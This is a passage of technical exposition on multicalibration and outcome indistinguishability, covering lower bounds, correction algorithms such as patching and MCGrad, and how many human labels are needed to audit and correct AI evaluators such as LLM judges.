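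The bound for code access is worse still because the distinguishers may grow along with the code they read. If they can make only limited use of the code, so that their extra size grows roughly as the square root of its length, a predictor of size O(s/ε⁴) suffices. (These bounds only concern the size of the finished predictor. Finding a distinguisher with a large advantage can itself be very hard, even with cases only.)

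The blow-up from queries comes from distinguishers that query the predictor while the developer is still correcting it. The distinguishers could query the original judge instead. For example, the auditor in the earlier example could define a group as "pairs on which the original judge favors whichever response comes first" and require the corrected scores to be calibrated there. The original judge is then a fixed part of each distinguisher, and the O(s/ε²) bound applies, with s large enough to include the judge. The certificate would still not cover new inconsistencies in the corrected judge.

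### Why some predictors cannot be small

Dwork and colleagues also give evidence that some of this growth is unavoidable for auditors with queries. Their example uses cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all linked to one another. Each case is a network of n points and a number i, and the label answers a yes-or-no question about how many cliques of i points the network contains.

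Counting large cliques is slow, but checking a count is quick if the counts of smaller cliques are available. The check takes each point in turn and counts the cliques of i − 1 points among its neighbors. Adding these counts over all n points gives i times the number of cliques of i points, because each clique is counted once for each of its members. A distinguisher can get the smaller counts by querying the predictor. If the predictor is right about triangles, the distinguisher can check it on cliques of four points, then five, and so on. A further step corrects for occasional wrong answers. Each distinguisher takes about n³ steps, however large the cliques are.

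To withstand all these distinguishers, the predictor has to be right about cliques of every size up to some maximum k. The paper assumes that counting cliques of k points takes at least n^(αk) steps, for some constant α above zero. If so, no substantially faster predictor satisfies OI with queries at a tolerance of 1/(100k). A developer may therefore need a predictor that takes a great deal of computation even when the auditors use little, which cannot happen when the auditors see only cases and scores. In terms of the tolerance ε, the predictor's running time has to grow at least as n^Ω(1/ε), where Ω marks a lower bound up to a constant. The construction above needs an exponent of order 1/ε², so the running time actually required lies somewhere between the two. The same lower bound applies to auditors with the code, if they have the resources to run it.

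A second lower bound rests on a milder assumption, BPP ≠ PSPACE, which means that some problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size have no polynomial-time randomized algorithm. The conclusion is also weaker, because the labels in this example take exponential time to compute and the tolerance has to shrink as the cases get larger.

### The clique assumption after the results of 2026

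The fastest known way to count cliques uses matrix multiplication, so recent progress there bears on the first lower bound. If multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω steps, counting cliques of k points takes about n^(ωk/3) when k is divisible by 3. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the best known value of ω was about 2.371 in 2024. OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4 in October 2026 and a proof in November that no method can do better. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit version of the method.

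For cliques of 30 points, this lowers the time from about n^23.7 to n^22.5. The exponent is now 0.75k instead of 0.79k, so it is still proportional to k. This doesn't refute the assumption, but α can be at most 0.75. Since ω is exactly 9/4, faster matrix multiplication cannot lower the exponent further, but a different way of counting cliques might.

Other results from 2026 have done more damage by removing reasons to believe the assumption. Dwork and colleagues supported it partly with the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that certain logic puzzles take time exponential in the number of variables. Earlier work had shown that ETH would be false if one could find cliques of k points in much less than n^(αk) steps for every α. *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) reports that ETH and several related hypotheses have been refuted with the help of AI tools. One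 of these related hypotheses is the 3SUM hypothesis, the simplest case of another conjecture that the 2020 paper cites in support of the assumption.

The fall of ETH does not by itself provide a faster way to count cliques, and *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* still gives n^(ωk/3) as the fastest known time. The fall of ETH also doesn't settle its counting version, which the 2020 paper also cites, since counting all solutions to a puzzle may be harder than finding one. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, disproved a conjecture with a similar name and credited the result almost entirely to AI. That conjecture concerns hypergraphs, where each link joins three or more points. For ordinary networks, methods faster than n^k have long existed, and even the new hypergraph algorithms have an exponent proportional to k.

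The clique assumption therefore remains unrefuted, but it has less support than in 2020. The lower bound could hold even if the assumption partly failed, because the formal theorem accepts any lower bound on the time needed to count cliques. If the exponent in that time grew more slowly than k but still without limit, no fixed polynomial in the distinguishers' running time would be enough for the predictor. The refutation of ETH does not affect the second lower bound, because faster but still superpolynomial algorithms for logic puzzles are compatible with BPP ≠ PSPACE.

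### Do auditors of evaluators need queries?

Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors should at the very least be able to query the risk-prediction programs that American courts often use, because a log of past predictions is not enough. An auditor who can query the program may be able to run much stronger tests with the same amount of computation.

Queries make an audit stronger when the auditor can choose them in response to a particular case, for example by swapping the order of two responses in it. Suppose a developer opens its API to an auditor for two weeks, closes it, and then hands over a log of cases, scores and labels. The auditor can use the two weeks to make notes about the evaluator, but Dwork and colleagues prove that such an audit is no stronger than one with scores alone, provided that the class of distinguishers covers every possible set of notes. An access agreement for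 evaluators should therefore keep the API open after the auditor has received the log.

The argument is also weaker for evaluators because the clique example relies on an exact rule connecting each hard case to easier ones, and nobody knows such a rule for human preferences. Looser connections exist. Reversing the order of two responses should not change which one people prefer, and a reader can often judge a long argument by checking its steps. Prover-estimator debate, a method for supervising AI systems, also breaks hard questions into easier ones. But the theorem does not establish how much queries help when the connections are this loose. The order example may be the better argument for evaluators, since it needs no complexity theory and only one extra query per case.

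A log could include the score for each pair in reversed order, which would be enough for the order example. It could also include scores for other variants, such as translations or padded versions. But the developer would then know in advance which variants the auditor would check and could tune the evaluator on them. With open queries, the auditor can try a new variant after seeing a suspicious case.

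Queries reveal how an evaluator scores a new case but not what people would prefer, so the auditor needs as many human labels to estimate an advantage as it would without queries. The theory also assumes that the evaluator is a fixed function, so its guarantees no longer hold if the developer updates the model after the audit or gives auditors a different version. Queries make it easier to find faults, but the lower bounds suggest that a regulator should be careful about demanding OI against every computationally efficient auditor with queries. For some kinds of labels, no computationally feasible evaluator may be able to satisfy that demand. A regulator could more realistically require a certificate of OI against a stated list of query-based distinguishers.

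### Auditors with more computing power than the evaluator

In the bounds for cases and scores, the predictor is larger than the distinguishers it withstands by a factor of order 1/ε². This gap would be a problem for a small evaluator whose auditors use much larger models. Dwork and Tankala (2026), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, point out that the 2020 theorem on code access already avoids the gap, even though three arguments in the literature appeared to show that it was inevitable. The theorem avoids it because a distinguisher that reads the predictor's entire code has to be larger than the predictor. They call a predictor that withstands distinguishers far larger than itself a supersimulator.

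Suppose each case is a string of n bits and the labels follow any rule. For every exponent k and tolerance ε, there is a size s and a predictor of at most s gates such that no distinguisher of up to s^k gates has an advantage above ε. If k is 100 and s turned out to be a million, no distinguisher of up to 10⁶⁰⁰ gates would have an advantage above ε.

The older results fix the auditor's size first and then supply a predictor to match. In the new result, we can't choose s because it depends on the labels. This helps because s can grow during the construction. The construction starts with a small predictor and searches for a distinguisher of up to s^k gates with an advantage above ε. If there is one, it is used to correct the predictor, which may become far larger, and the search is repeated with the limit raised accordingly. As in the 2020 proof, only a limited number of corrections are possible,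 so the search eventually finds no such distinguisher.

Supersimulators make the four levels of access less important. A distinguisher much larger than the predictor can contain a complete copy of it. A predictor that withstands all distinguishers of that size, even if they see only the cases, therefore also withstands auditors who can query it or read its code, as long as their distinguishers stay within the size limit after the copy is added. Greater computing power also does not guarantee that an auditor will find errors in individual scores, because a supersimulator can make errors that no distinguisher within the limit can detect.

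The theorem guarantees very little in practice. For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, Dwork and Tankala give a range for s that extends up to n to the power 10³⁰⁰, far beyond any model anyone could build. The theorem also doesn't contradict the lower bound from cliques, because a predictor of the guaranteed size may be large enough to count all the cliques.

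## Algorithms that find and correct group errors

Dwork and colleagues construct an indistinguishable predictor by correcting a predictor wherever some distinguisher has a large advantage. When the distinguishers are groups and confidence bands, the same procedure can repair an existing evaluator. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues published this algorithm in the paper that introduced multicalibration. Later methods differ mainly in how they search for errors and how many they correct at once.

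### The patching algorithm

The algorithm takes as input the evaluator's scores, a set of labeled cases, a family of groups and a tolerance. It divides each group into cells by score range, so one cell might contain the medical prompts scored between 0.7 and 0.8.

1. Compute the average residual in every cell, skipping cells with too few cases.
2. Pick the cell with the largest error. If even that error is within the tolerance, stop.
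3. Add the cell's average residual to every score in it. If all its cases have the same score, this replaces the score with the observed rate.
4. Sort the cases into bands again by their new scores, and return to step 1.

Each correction in step 3 is called a patch. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues patch any cell outside the tolerance, not necessarily the worst one, and the algorithm eventually stops with either choice.

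The corrected evaluator is the original one plus a list of patches. A new response gets its original score, then each patch in order adjusts the score if the response falls into that patch's cell. The original evaluator doesn't change, so an auditor can patch a judge that is available only through an API. An auditor can check thousands of groups one by one, but finding errors in a family of groups too large to list is a learning problem, which can be computationally hard.

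### Why it stops

Because groups overlap, correcting one group can undo part of the correction to another. Suppose half of all prompts are in Hindi, half ask for code, and a quarter do both. A judge scores every response 0.5, but people accept 60% of the responses in each group. For simplicity, we ignore the bands and correct whole groups. Raising the Hindi scores by 0.1 fixes Hindi and halves the error on code. Raising the code scores by the remaining 0.05 then leaves Hindi 0.025 too high. Lowering Hindi by 0.025 leaves code 0.0125 too low, and so on. Each correction is half the size of the one before, so the errors shrink toward zero.

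The general argument uses the Brier score. Among cases with score v and observed rate r, the average squared error is r(1 − r) + (v − r)². A patch sets v equal to r, which removes the second term and leaves all cases outside the cell alone. The Brier score for the whole population therefore falls by

(the cell's share of cases) × (v − r)².

In the example, the first three corrections lower it by 0.005, 0.00125 and 0.0003. The formula also holds for a band with several scores if the average residual replaces r − v.

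The Brier score cannot go below zero, so the number of patches is limited. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and the smallest cell the algorithm will correct is 1% of one of 23 equally common languages. Each patch then lowers the Brier score by at least 0.0000043, so an evaluator that starts at 0.21 needs at most about 48,000 patches. Patches to larger cells or for larger errors lower the score much more, so fewer are possible. The number of groups does not change the limit, only how long each search takes.

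### A run on medical prompts

Consider again the judge with backward medical scores. Its medical responses form two cells, each with a quarter of all cases.

| | Responses first scored 0.6 | Responses first scored 0.8 | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.8 | 0.6 | |
| Score at the start | 0.6 | 0.8 | |
| After the first patch | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.010 |
| After the second patch | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.005 |

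The first patch raises 0.6 to 0.8, which is correct for those responses but merges the two cells, so all medical responses now have the same score. People accept 70% of these responses, so the second patch lowers their scores to 0.7. Starting with the other cell leads to the same result.

The judge is now calibrated on medical prompts, but it no longer separates the two kinds of response. The original scores were backward, but anyone who knew that could have used them to find the better answers. Correcting the two cells separately would have lowered the Brier score by 0.020 instead of 0.015. A multicalibration certificate would hold for either version, which is another reason to report the Brier score with it.

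One remedy is to define the bands by the initial predictor's scores. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) gives a general form of the algorithm with this option. "Medical, originally scored 0.8" is then still a cell after the first patch, and the second patch can lower it to 0.6. Bands based only on the original scores would not guarantee that the new scores are calibrated, so an auditor should also use bands based on the new scores.

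### Regression and boosting

For multiaccuracy, one regression can replace the sequence of patches. Fitting a linear regression to the residuals makes the remaining residuals average zero on every group whose indicator (1 for members, 0 for everyone else) is among the inputs. In the example with Hindi and code, regressing the residuals on the two indicators adds about 0.067 for each group in one step, the same values that the alternating corrections converge to.

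However, the model has to include the group indicators. Ye and Li simulated data with two group attributes and compared a linear model with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The forest often had lower squared error overall but larger errors on groups. When they left out the group attributes, the linear model's group errors grew too.

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, use a learning algorithm to find the groups. In each round, the algorithm is trained to predict the model's current residuals from the features of a fresh batch of labeled cases. If its predictions correlate with the residuals, the method uses them to correct the scores. It searches all cases together, and also searches separately among those the original model scored above 1/2 and those it scored below, because false alarms and misses may have different causes. In tests on face images, medical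 data and incomes, accuracy improved for minority groups even though the algorithm did not receive group membership as a feature.

On the face images, the search worked better with features from a separate network trained without labels than with the internal features of the audited model. An auditor of a reward model might also do better with an independent representation of the responses, since the reward model may have discarded information that would reveal its errors.

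Methods of this kind resemble boosting, a technique that builds an accurate predictor from many weak ones, often by fitting each to the errors that remain. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, make the connection exact. They prove that a predictor is multicalibrated if and only if, among the cases at each score, no function in the class predicts the labels better than the score itself. (The class must allow rescaling and adding constants, as linear functions and regression trees do.)

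The algorithm of Globus-Harris and colleagues follows directly from this. In each round, for each score, it fits a regression to the labels of the cases with that score and replaces the score with the regression's predictions, rounded to a fixed grid. It stops when the squared error hardly falls any more. They measure multicalibration error by squaring the error at each score before averaging over the scores. The algorithm needs at most 20 rounds to bring this measure below 0.1 on a family of groups, and at most 200 to bring it below 0.01, which keeps the unsquared error defined earlier below 0.1.

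This algorithm updates all scores at the same time, so it avoids the collision in the medical example. With an indicator for medical prompts, the regression at 0.6 gives 0.8 for medical responses and 0.4 for the others, and the regression at 0.8 gives 0.6 and 1.0 respectively, so all four cells are correct after one round.

Globus-Harris and colleagues also show that multicalibration guarantees the best possible predictions exactly when, for every set of cases where the true probabilities vary, the class contains a function that beats a constant guess on that set. The earlier example with odd and even numbers of attributes fails this condition, which is why a constant score could be multicalibrated there.

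### MCGrad

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGrad* that engineers at Meta often struggled to say which groups a model should protect. Their algorithm needs only features, such as a user's age and country, and searches for the groups itself.

MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a sequence of small trees, each correcting the errors left by those before it. A tree sorts cases into leaves by asking yes-or-no questions about their features, and MCGrad includes the current score among the features. For an evaluator, a leaf might hold Hindi responses of over 300 words with a score between 0.7 and 0.8. This leaf is a cell as defined earlier, and the tree's adjustment there works like a patch. After the scores change, the old leaves may no longer match the new bands, so MCGrad runs another round with the new scores as input.

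MCGrad limits overfitting in two ways. It stops before the round that would raise the loss on held-out cases, even if that is the first round and the model stays unchanged. It also requires more cases in leaves with extreme scores. At a score of 0.99, a leaf needs about 2,000 cases, because a smaller one could easily contain no negative labels and push the score to 1.

The stopping rule protects overall performance, but it does not bound the error on any group. An auditor who wants to certify such a bound still has to test the corrected scores on fresh labels.

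Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets about people, using it to correct logistic regression models. They measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any of a large collection of automatically generated groups. MCGrad reduced this figure by 56.1% on average, compared with 1.4% for the original patching algorithm, which worked from a short list of fewer than 15 groups per dataset. When only the listed groups were measured, the average reductions were 54% for MCGrad, 36% for the patching algorithm, and 51% for a competing tree method that also received the list.

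MCGrad also improved the log loss by 10.4% on average, but much of that gain may have little to do with calibration. Boosted trees are often better predictors than logistic regression, so adding them to a weak model should help anyway. On national income data, the full version cut the log loss from 0.471 to 0.392, while a variant that used only the group features cut it to 0.461. However, the variant's worst error on the listed groups was smaller, at 0.015 compared with 0.031. An auditor who knows which groups matter should therefore give the algorithm only the features that define those groups.

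Meta's own models were a harder test, because 27 of them already used boosted trees and Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method. In live comparisons, MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of the 27, and Meta switched to the corrected versions. On a second platform, it improved the log loss for 88.7% of 120 models and the ECE for 86.0%. By the time of the paper, Meta was using it on hundreds of models, which together made over a million predictions per second. MCGrad's speed helped, since with 1,000 groups it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 microseconds for the patching algorithm.

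These production figures describe overall performance, so they do not show how much group errors fell. Some models also got worse. In a later batch of 65, the ECE rose by at least 26% for about a tenth. Tax and colleagues looked into a sample of the failures and found that most came from mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and test cases from different populations. The paper did not test text or images. To use MCGrad on an LLM judge, a developer would first have to turn prompts and responses into features, such as language, topic and length.

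### When correction is worth the labels

The guarantee that every patch lowers the squared error assumes that the observed rates are the true ones. If a cell has n labels and a true rate of r, the observed rate has a variance of r(1 − r)/n. For a true rate of 0.8 and 16 labels, the variance is 0.01, so a patch raises the squared error on average if the score was off by less than 0.1. Searching for the cells with the largest observed errors makes this worse, because chance has often exaggerated the errors in those cells.

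Hansen, Devic and colleagues examined how much this matters in practice in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024). They used five tabular datasets about people, two text datasets and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. The models ranged from decision trees to fine-tuned language models with up to 90 million parameters, far smaller than today's evaluators. In more than 40,000 runs, they compared ordinary training, ordinary recalibration, the patching algorithm and a newer family of algorithms based on two-player games. Their main measure was the largest calibration error on any group, calculated with a smoothed version of ECE.

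On the tabular data, models often needed no correction after ordinary training. Small neural networks gained little or nothing from correction on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, a dataset of mortgage applications, correction lowered the worst group error by 0.03 to 0.07 for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. Models that were poorly calibrated before correction, such as naive Bayes, almost always improved by 0.05 or more.

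But ordinary recalibration often achieved nearly as much. Isotonic regression, which fits the labels with a function that never decreases as the score rises, cut the worst group error of naive Bayes on medical survey data from 0.287 to 0.122 without using the groups. It applies the same correction to every group, so it works when their errors point in the same direction. It would not help the judge with backward medical scores, because that judge is already calibrated overall.

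Correction helped more on text and images, where the patching algorithm lowered the worst group error in five of six experiments. For a model that classified tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For toxic comment detection, the task closest to an evaluator's, patching lowered the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression lowered it further, to 0.032. On product reviews, patching lowered the error from 0.094 to 0.047, compared with 0.078 for isotonic regression, but accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%.

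Correcting group errors can lower accuracy partly because the model can't train on the labels held out for correction. For neural networks on the mortgage data, the worst group error was lowest when Hansen and colleagues held out 40% of the training data for correction, but accuracy was highest when they held out only 10%. The difference in accuracy was about two percentage points. Reusing the training data for correction usually gave no benefit, and on credit data it often raised the worst group error by 0.05 to 0.1. A neural network tends to fit its training cases so closely that its errors don't show up on them. The developer of a reward model must likewise divide preference labels between training and correction. A prompted judge needs no labels for training, so all of them can be used to correct and test it.

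The algorithms also need tuning. Many settings gave no improvement over the uncorrected model, and the best setting varied with the dataset and the model. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying isotonic regression first and checking whether the worst group error is already acceptable.

Tax and colleagues dispute two of these findings, that isotonic regression is often competitive and that better group calibration may reduce accuracy. They reused the 2024 study's groups and its code for the patching algorithm, so the results are fairly comparable, although they corrected only the predictions of logistic regression. The table gives the worst group error on five of their datasets, using the same smoothed measure.

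| Dataset | Cases | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Patching | MCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical visits | 11,079 | 0.082 | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.076 |
| Credit default | 30,000 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Mortgages | 114,185 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Employment | 3,207,990 | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Health insurance | 3,207,990 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.032 | 0.011 |

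The two studies disagree less than they seem to. On the two smallest datasets, no method clearly beat isotonic regression, and patching made the medical predictions worse. On the two largest, both group methods were far ahead. The datasets differ in more than size, but we would expect this pattern if noise in small cells is the main obstacle. An auditor with ten thousand human judgments of an evaluator has a dataset much closer in size to the smallest in the table than to the largest.

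## How many labels an audit needs

Ten thousand human judgments can be enough to check an evaluator on a thousand groups at once, but may be too few to correct its errors in small groups. For a check, the auditor chooses the evaluator, the groups and the bands before collecting any labels, and then only has to estimate errors. To correct the evaluator, the auditor also has to learn the right scores from the labels.

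### Checking a fixed evaluator

An audit with 1,000 groups and ten confidence bands has 10,000 cells. For each cell, let Z be the residual Y − f(X) if a case falls in the cell and zero otherwise. The cell's error is the average of Z over the whole population, and the auditor estimates it by averaging Z over n labeled cases drawn at random.

Z always lies between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

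Pr[the estimate is off by more than t] ≤ 2 exp(−nt²/2).

The chance that at least one of M estimates is off by more than t is at most M times as large, whether or not the cells overlap. (This step is called the union bound.) Setting the result equal to a failure chance δ and solving for n gives

n = (2/t²) ln(2M/δ).

With M = 10,000, t = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 800 × 12.9, or about 10,300 labels. If the largest error in the sample is 0.01, the auditor can certify with 95% confidence that no cell has an error above 0.06.

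The number of groups has little effect on the label count because it enters the formula only through a logarithm. A million groups would raise the count from 10,300 to about 15,800, whereas halving the tolerance would raise it to about 41,300. The formula is also conservative because it uses a range of 2 for Z. Within a band of width 0.1, the values of Z span a range of only 1.1, and using that range cuts the 10,300 labels to about 3,100.

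This certificate bounds the error in each cell separately, but the multicalibration formula adds up the errors in a group's ten bands. With an error of up to 0.06 in each band, the total could still reach 0.6. Bounding the total takes surprisingly few labels. The sum of the absolute errors equals the largest sum obtainable by giving each band's error a plus or minus sign. Ten bands have 1,024 sign patterns, so with 1,000 groups the auditor has about a million averages to estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 13,500 labels are enough.

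*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) extends this argument to families with too many groups to count. Up to logarithmic factors, (d + m)/ε² labels are enough to estimate the multicalibration error of an evaluator with m different scores to within ε. The VC dimension d measures how varied the family is, and is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups.

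### Rare cells

A population-averaged tolerance of 0.05 does not constrain a cell that holds 1% of cases, as with the Greek answers earlier. The cell's error, weighted by its share of cases, is at most 0.01. An average error of ten percentage points within the cell adds only 0.001 to the population average.

Hoeffding's inequality would ask for almost 26 million labels to estimate the cell's error to within 0.001, because it ignores the fact that Z is zero for 99% of cases. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance of Z into account:

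Pr[the estimate is off by more than t] ≤ 2 exp(−nt² / (2σ² + 2t/3)).

If the residuals in the cell have a variance of 0.25, as they do when people are equally likely to choose either option, σ² is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. With the same 10,000 cells and 5% failure chance, n is roughly 73,000 labels, and about 730 of them fall in the cell.

With that many labels, an auditor can flag every cell whose observed error exceeds ten points and rarely raise a false alarm, but would miss a cell whose true error is exactly ten points about half the time. To reliably distinguish such a cell from one with no error, the auditor needs to estimate each cell's error to within five points, which takes about 275,000 labels.

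An auditor can examine a particular rare cell with fewer labels by sending annotators cases from that cell alone. Membership depends only on the prompt, the responses and the score, so the auditor knows it before paying for a label. About 730 labels then give the same precision in that cell as 73,000 drawn from all cases. The saving disappears if the auditor needs that precision in a hundred separate cells, although overlapping cells can share labels.

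### Errors that no sample can measure

*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* shows that averaging within bands can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it, because errors of opposite sign in the same band cancel. The width of the bands is a compromise, since narrower bands reduce this cancellation but each holds fewer labels. In the test for overall calibration that the paper analyzes, an auditor who quadruples the number of bands needs about twice as many labels to detect an error of the same measured size.

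Some measures require bands or other assumptions. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate the exact squared calibration error from a finite sample without assumptions about how the true rates vary with the score.

Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, found a similar obstacle to measuring the smallest change that would make an evaluator perfectly multicalibrated, an otherwise attractive measure. In their example, this distance is either zero or above 0.2, depending on whether the true probability for a single kind of case has one exact value, which no finite number of labels can establish. They propose a smoothed version that an auditor can estimate. They also defend weighting errors by group size, because otherwise a group too rare to appear in any realistic sample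 could determine the result.

### Learning a corrected evaluator

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (April 2026) gives the central result for learning. It proves that, up to logarithmic factors, ε⁻³ labels are necessary and sufficient to learn scores with multicalibration error ε, if the number of groups grows with 1/ε, even very slowly. At ε = 0.01, ε⁻³ is a million.

Plain calibration needs only about ε⁻² labels, or 10,000 at a tolerance of ε = 0.01, because the learner can predict the overall acceptance rate for every response. The exponent is also 2 for a fixed family of groups, since the learner can divide the cases by group membership and estimate one rate for each combination. But the number of combinations can double with every added group, so the smaller exponent helps little when the list of groups is realistically long.

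The proof that ε⁻³ labels are necessary uses an example where such shortcuts fail. Suppose there are about 1/ε equally common types of response, and people accept each type slightly more often than the one before. Each acceptance rate also contains a hidden shift of about ε, up or down. Because the rates rise from type to type, any given score is too high for every type up to some point and too low for every type after it. Groups in the family can be combined to approximately pick out any such stretch of types. A multicalibrated evaluator must therefore score most types close to their own rates, which reveals the hidden shifts. Finding each of the roughly 1/ε shifts takes about 1/ε² labels, so the total is about ε⁻³.

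Earlier guarantees required many more labels. When all are converted to the same measure of error, the original patching algorithm needed about ε⁻⁷ labels and Globus-Harris and colleagues' boosting algorithm about ε⁻¹⁰. Several methods from 2022 and 2023 reduced this to ε⁻⁴. At ε = 0.1, these figures are ten million, ten billion and ten thousand, compared with a thousand for the best possible rate. They describe the worst case and leave out constants, so they don't predict how many labels a method needs in practice, and an evaluator that starts out nearly right may need far fewer.

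The algorithm behind the April result produces randomized scores, so the same response can receive 0.3 on one day and 0.6 on the next. Replacing the randomized scores with fixed ones can break calibration. Suppose people accept every response of one kind and none of another, and the two kinds are equally common. A judge scores the good responses 2/3 with probability 2/3 and 1/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the bad ones. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but if the developer fixes one of the two scores for each kind of response, the ECE is at least 1/6, whichever scores the developer picks. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives this example and an algorithm that avoids the problem. The algorithm learns fixed scores from about ε⁻³ + ε⁻² ln|G| labels, where |G| is the number of groups. With 1,000 groups and ε = 0.01, the first term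 is a million labels and the second adds only about 69,000.

Calibrated multiaccuracy requires more labels with fixed scores than with randomized ones. Lu and colleagues prove that for moderately large families, randomized scores take about ε^(−5/2) labels and fixed ones about ε^(−8/3), multiplied by the cube root of ln|G|. At ε = 0.01, the powers of ε alone are 100,000 and about 215,000.

These rates assume a learner that can go through the groups one by one. If it can only call an optimization routine that returns the group that best fits some pattern, a rich family of groups requires more labels. Okoroafor shows that about d/ε³ labels are enough in that case, and that no such learner can use far fewer with a reasonable number of calls once d exceeds roughly 1/ε. For a VC dimension d of 100 and ε = 0.1, the requirement rises from about 11,000 labels to 100,000, again ignoring constants.

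Judges that return several linked scores need even more labels. For example, a judge might predict both the average rating that people will give a response and how much their ratings will vary. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) proves that calibrating k such predictions jointly takes about ε^−(k+2) labels, so the pair needs ε⁻⁴. The number grows with k because the learner can only average cases that match on every score. Predicting the variation alone would not avoid the need for these extra labels. In the paper's example, two cases have certain but opposite outcomes. Each has zero variance, but the two together have a variance of 1/4, so no single variance score is right both for each case separately and for the pair.

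### Cases that arrive in sequence

A deployed evaluator scores cases one after another, and users may change what they submit. In the online version, the forecaster scores each case and sees its label before scoring the next, and the guarantee must hold for any sequence of T cases. The error is summed over all cases rather than averaged.

Suppose the forecaster knew the true probability for each of T cases and rounded it to one of m scores. Rounding would add a total error of up to about T/m. If each score came up T/m times, the sum of the labels at each score would differ from its expected value by about √(T/m) by chance, which adds up to √(mT) over all the scores. Choosing m near T^(1/3) makes these two errors about equal and gives a total of about T^(2/3). For a million cases, this means 100 scores and a total error of about 10,000, or 0.01 per case. Existing algorithms achieve this rate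 without knowing the true probabilities, and averaging the rules they use along the way gives the ε⁻³ result for learning from a fixed sample.

A forecaster can improve plain calibration by giving slightly wrong scores so that past errors cancel, though the known improvement is tiny. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (January 2026) proves that this cannot work for multicalibration, where T^(2/3) is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. If group membership may depend on the score, the proof needs only three groups: cases scored well above their true probability, cases scored well below it, and the rest. A forecaster who often departs from the true probabilities builds up error in one of the first two groups, while one who stays close to them cannot cancel the noise in the third. If membership depends only on the case, the number of groups the proof needs grows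 roughly as the cube of ln T.

In the hard sequence, the cases cycle through a fixed list and the labels are independent coin tosses with known probabilities, so the sequence is not hostile. A developer who recalibrates a judge on live traffic therefore cannot expect a better guarantee just because users are not trying to cause trouble.

### Reading the multicalibration error as a test

The statistic proposed in *Measuring multi-calibration* avoids bands altogether. To compute it, an auditor sorts a group's n cases by score and finds the range of scores where the residuals add up to the largest total, positive or negative. Dividing the absolute value of that total by n gives the group's error D. If the scores were correct, the average residual in the group would have a standard deviation of

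σ = √(sum of f(X)(1 − f(X))) / n.

The multicalibration error is the largest value of D/σ over all groups. The paper also multiplies it by σ for the whole population, which puts it back on the scale of an ordinary calibration error.

Tax and colleagues point out that D measures how large an error is, while D/σ measures how strong the evidence for it is. With scores near 0.7, a D of 0.05 is about 2σ in a group of 400 cases and about 22σ in a group of 40,000.

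D averages about 1.6σ in a large group even when the evaluator is perfectly calibrated, because it is computed over the worst range of scores. Treating the running total of the residuals as a random walk gives a 5% cutoff of about 2.5σ for one group, so a D of 2σ is weak evidence of miscalibration. With 1,000 groups, the union bound raises the cutoff to about 4.4σ. These cutoffs are unreliable for groups of only a few dozen cases.

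The paper's census data show why group checks can matter after an ordinary recalibration. The task was to predict which households in Orange County, California, had a tablet computer. After isotonic regression, D for the whole population was 0.0138, slightly below the 0.0144 expected from chance. But the largest D/σ among about 1,000 automatically generated groups was 4.5, only just above the cutoff. With data from all of California and fewer household attributes, the largest value was about 6.1, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

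Without the noise scaling, the result on the California data would have been misleading. The largest unscaled D rose from 0.41 to 0.53 after recalibration, although the other measures improved. The group responsible was so small that chance alone would have produced a D of about 0.19.

With few labels, however, σ is large and almost any evaluator passes, so a low multicalibration error does not guarantee that the true error is small. To rule out errors above a stated size, an auditor needs a confidence bound like the one for the 10,000 cells.

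### What the labels record

As with outcome indistinguishability, an evaluator that reproduces its annotators' preference for longer responses can receive a perfect certificate. Adding groups for response length would not expose the problem, because the evaluator correctly predicts the annotators' preference for length. The certificate covers what these annotators choose, which may differ from what a careful expert would choose.

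More labels do not help when the labels are wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) studies annotators who sometimes misreport a true yes-or-no answer. Suppose an annotator accepts 90% of good responses and 20% of bad ones. If a share p of responses is good, the annotator accepts a share 0.2 + 0.7p. Among responses correctly scored 0.1, the annotator accepts 27%, so a perfect evaluator appears to be off by 0.17. A majority vote of three such annotators with independent errors would still accept about 19%.

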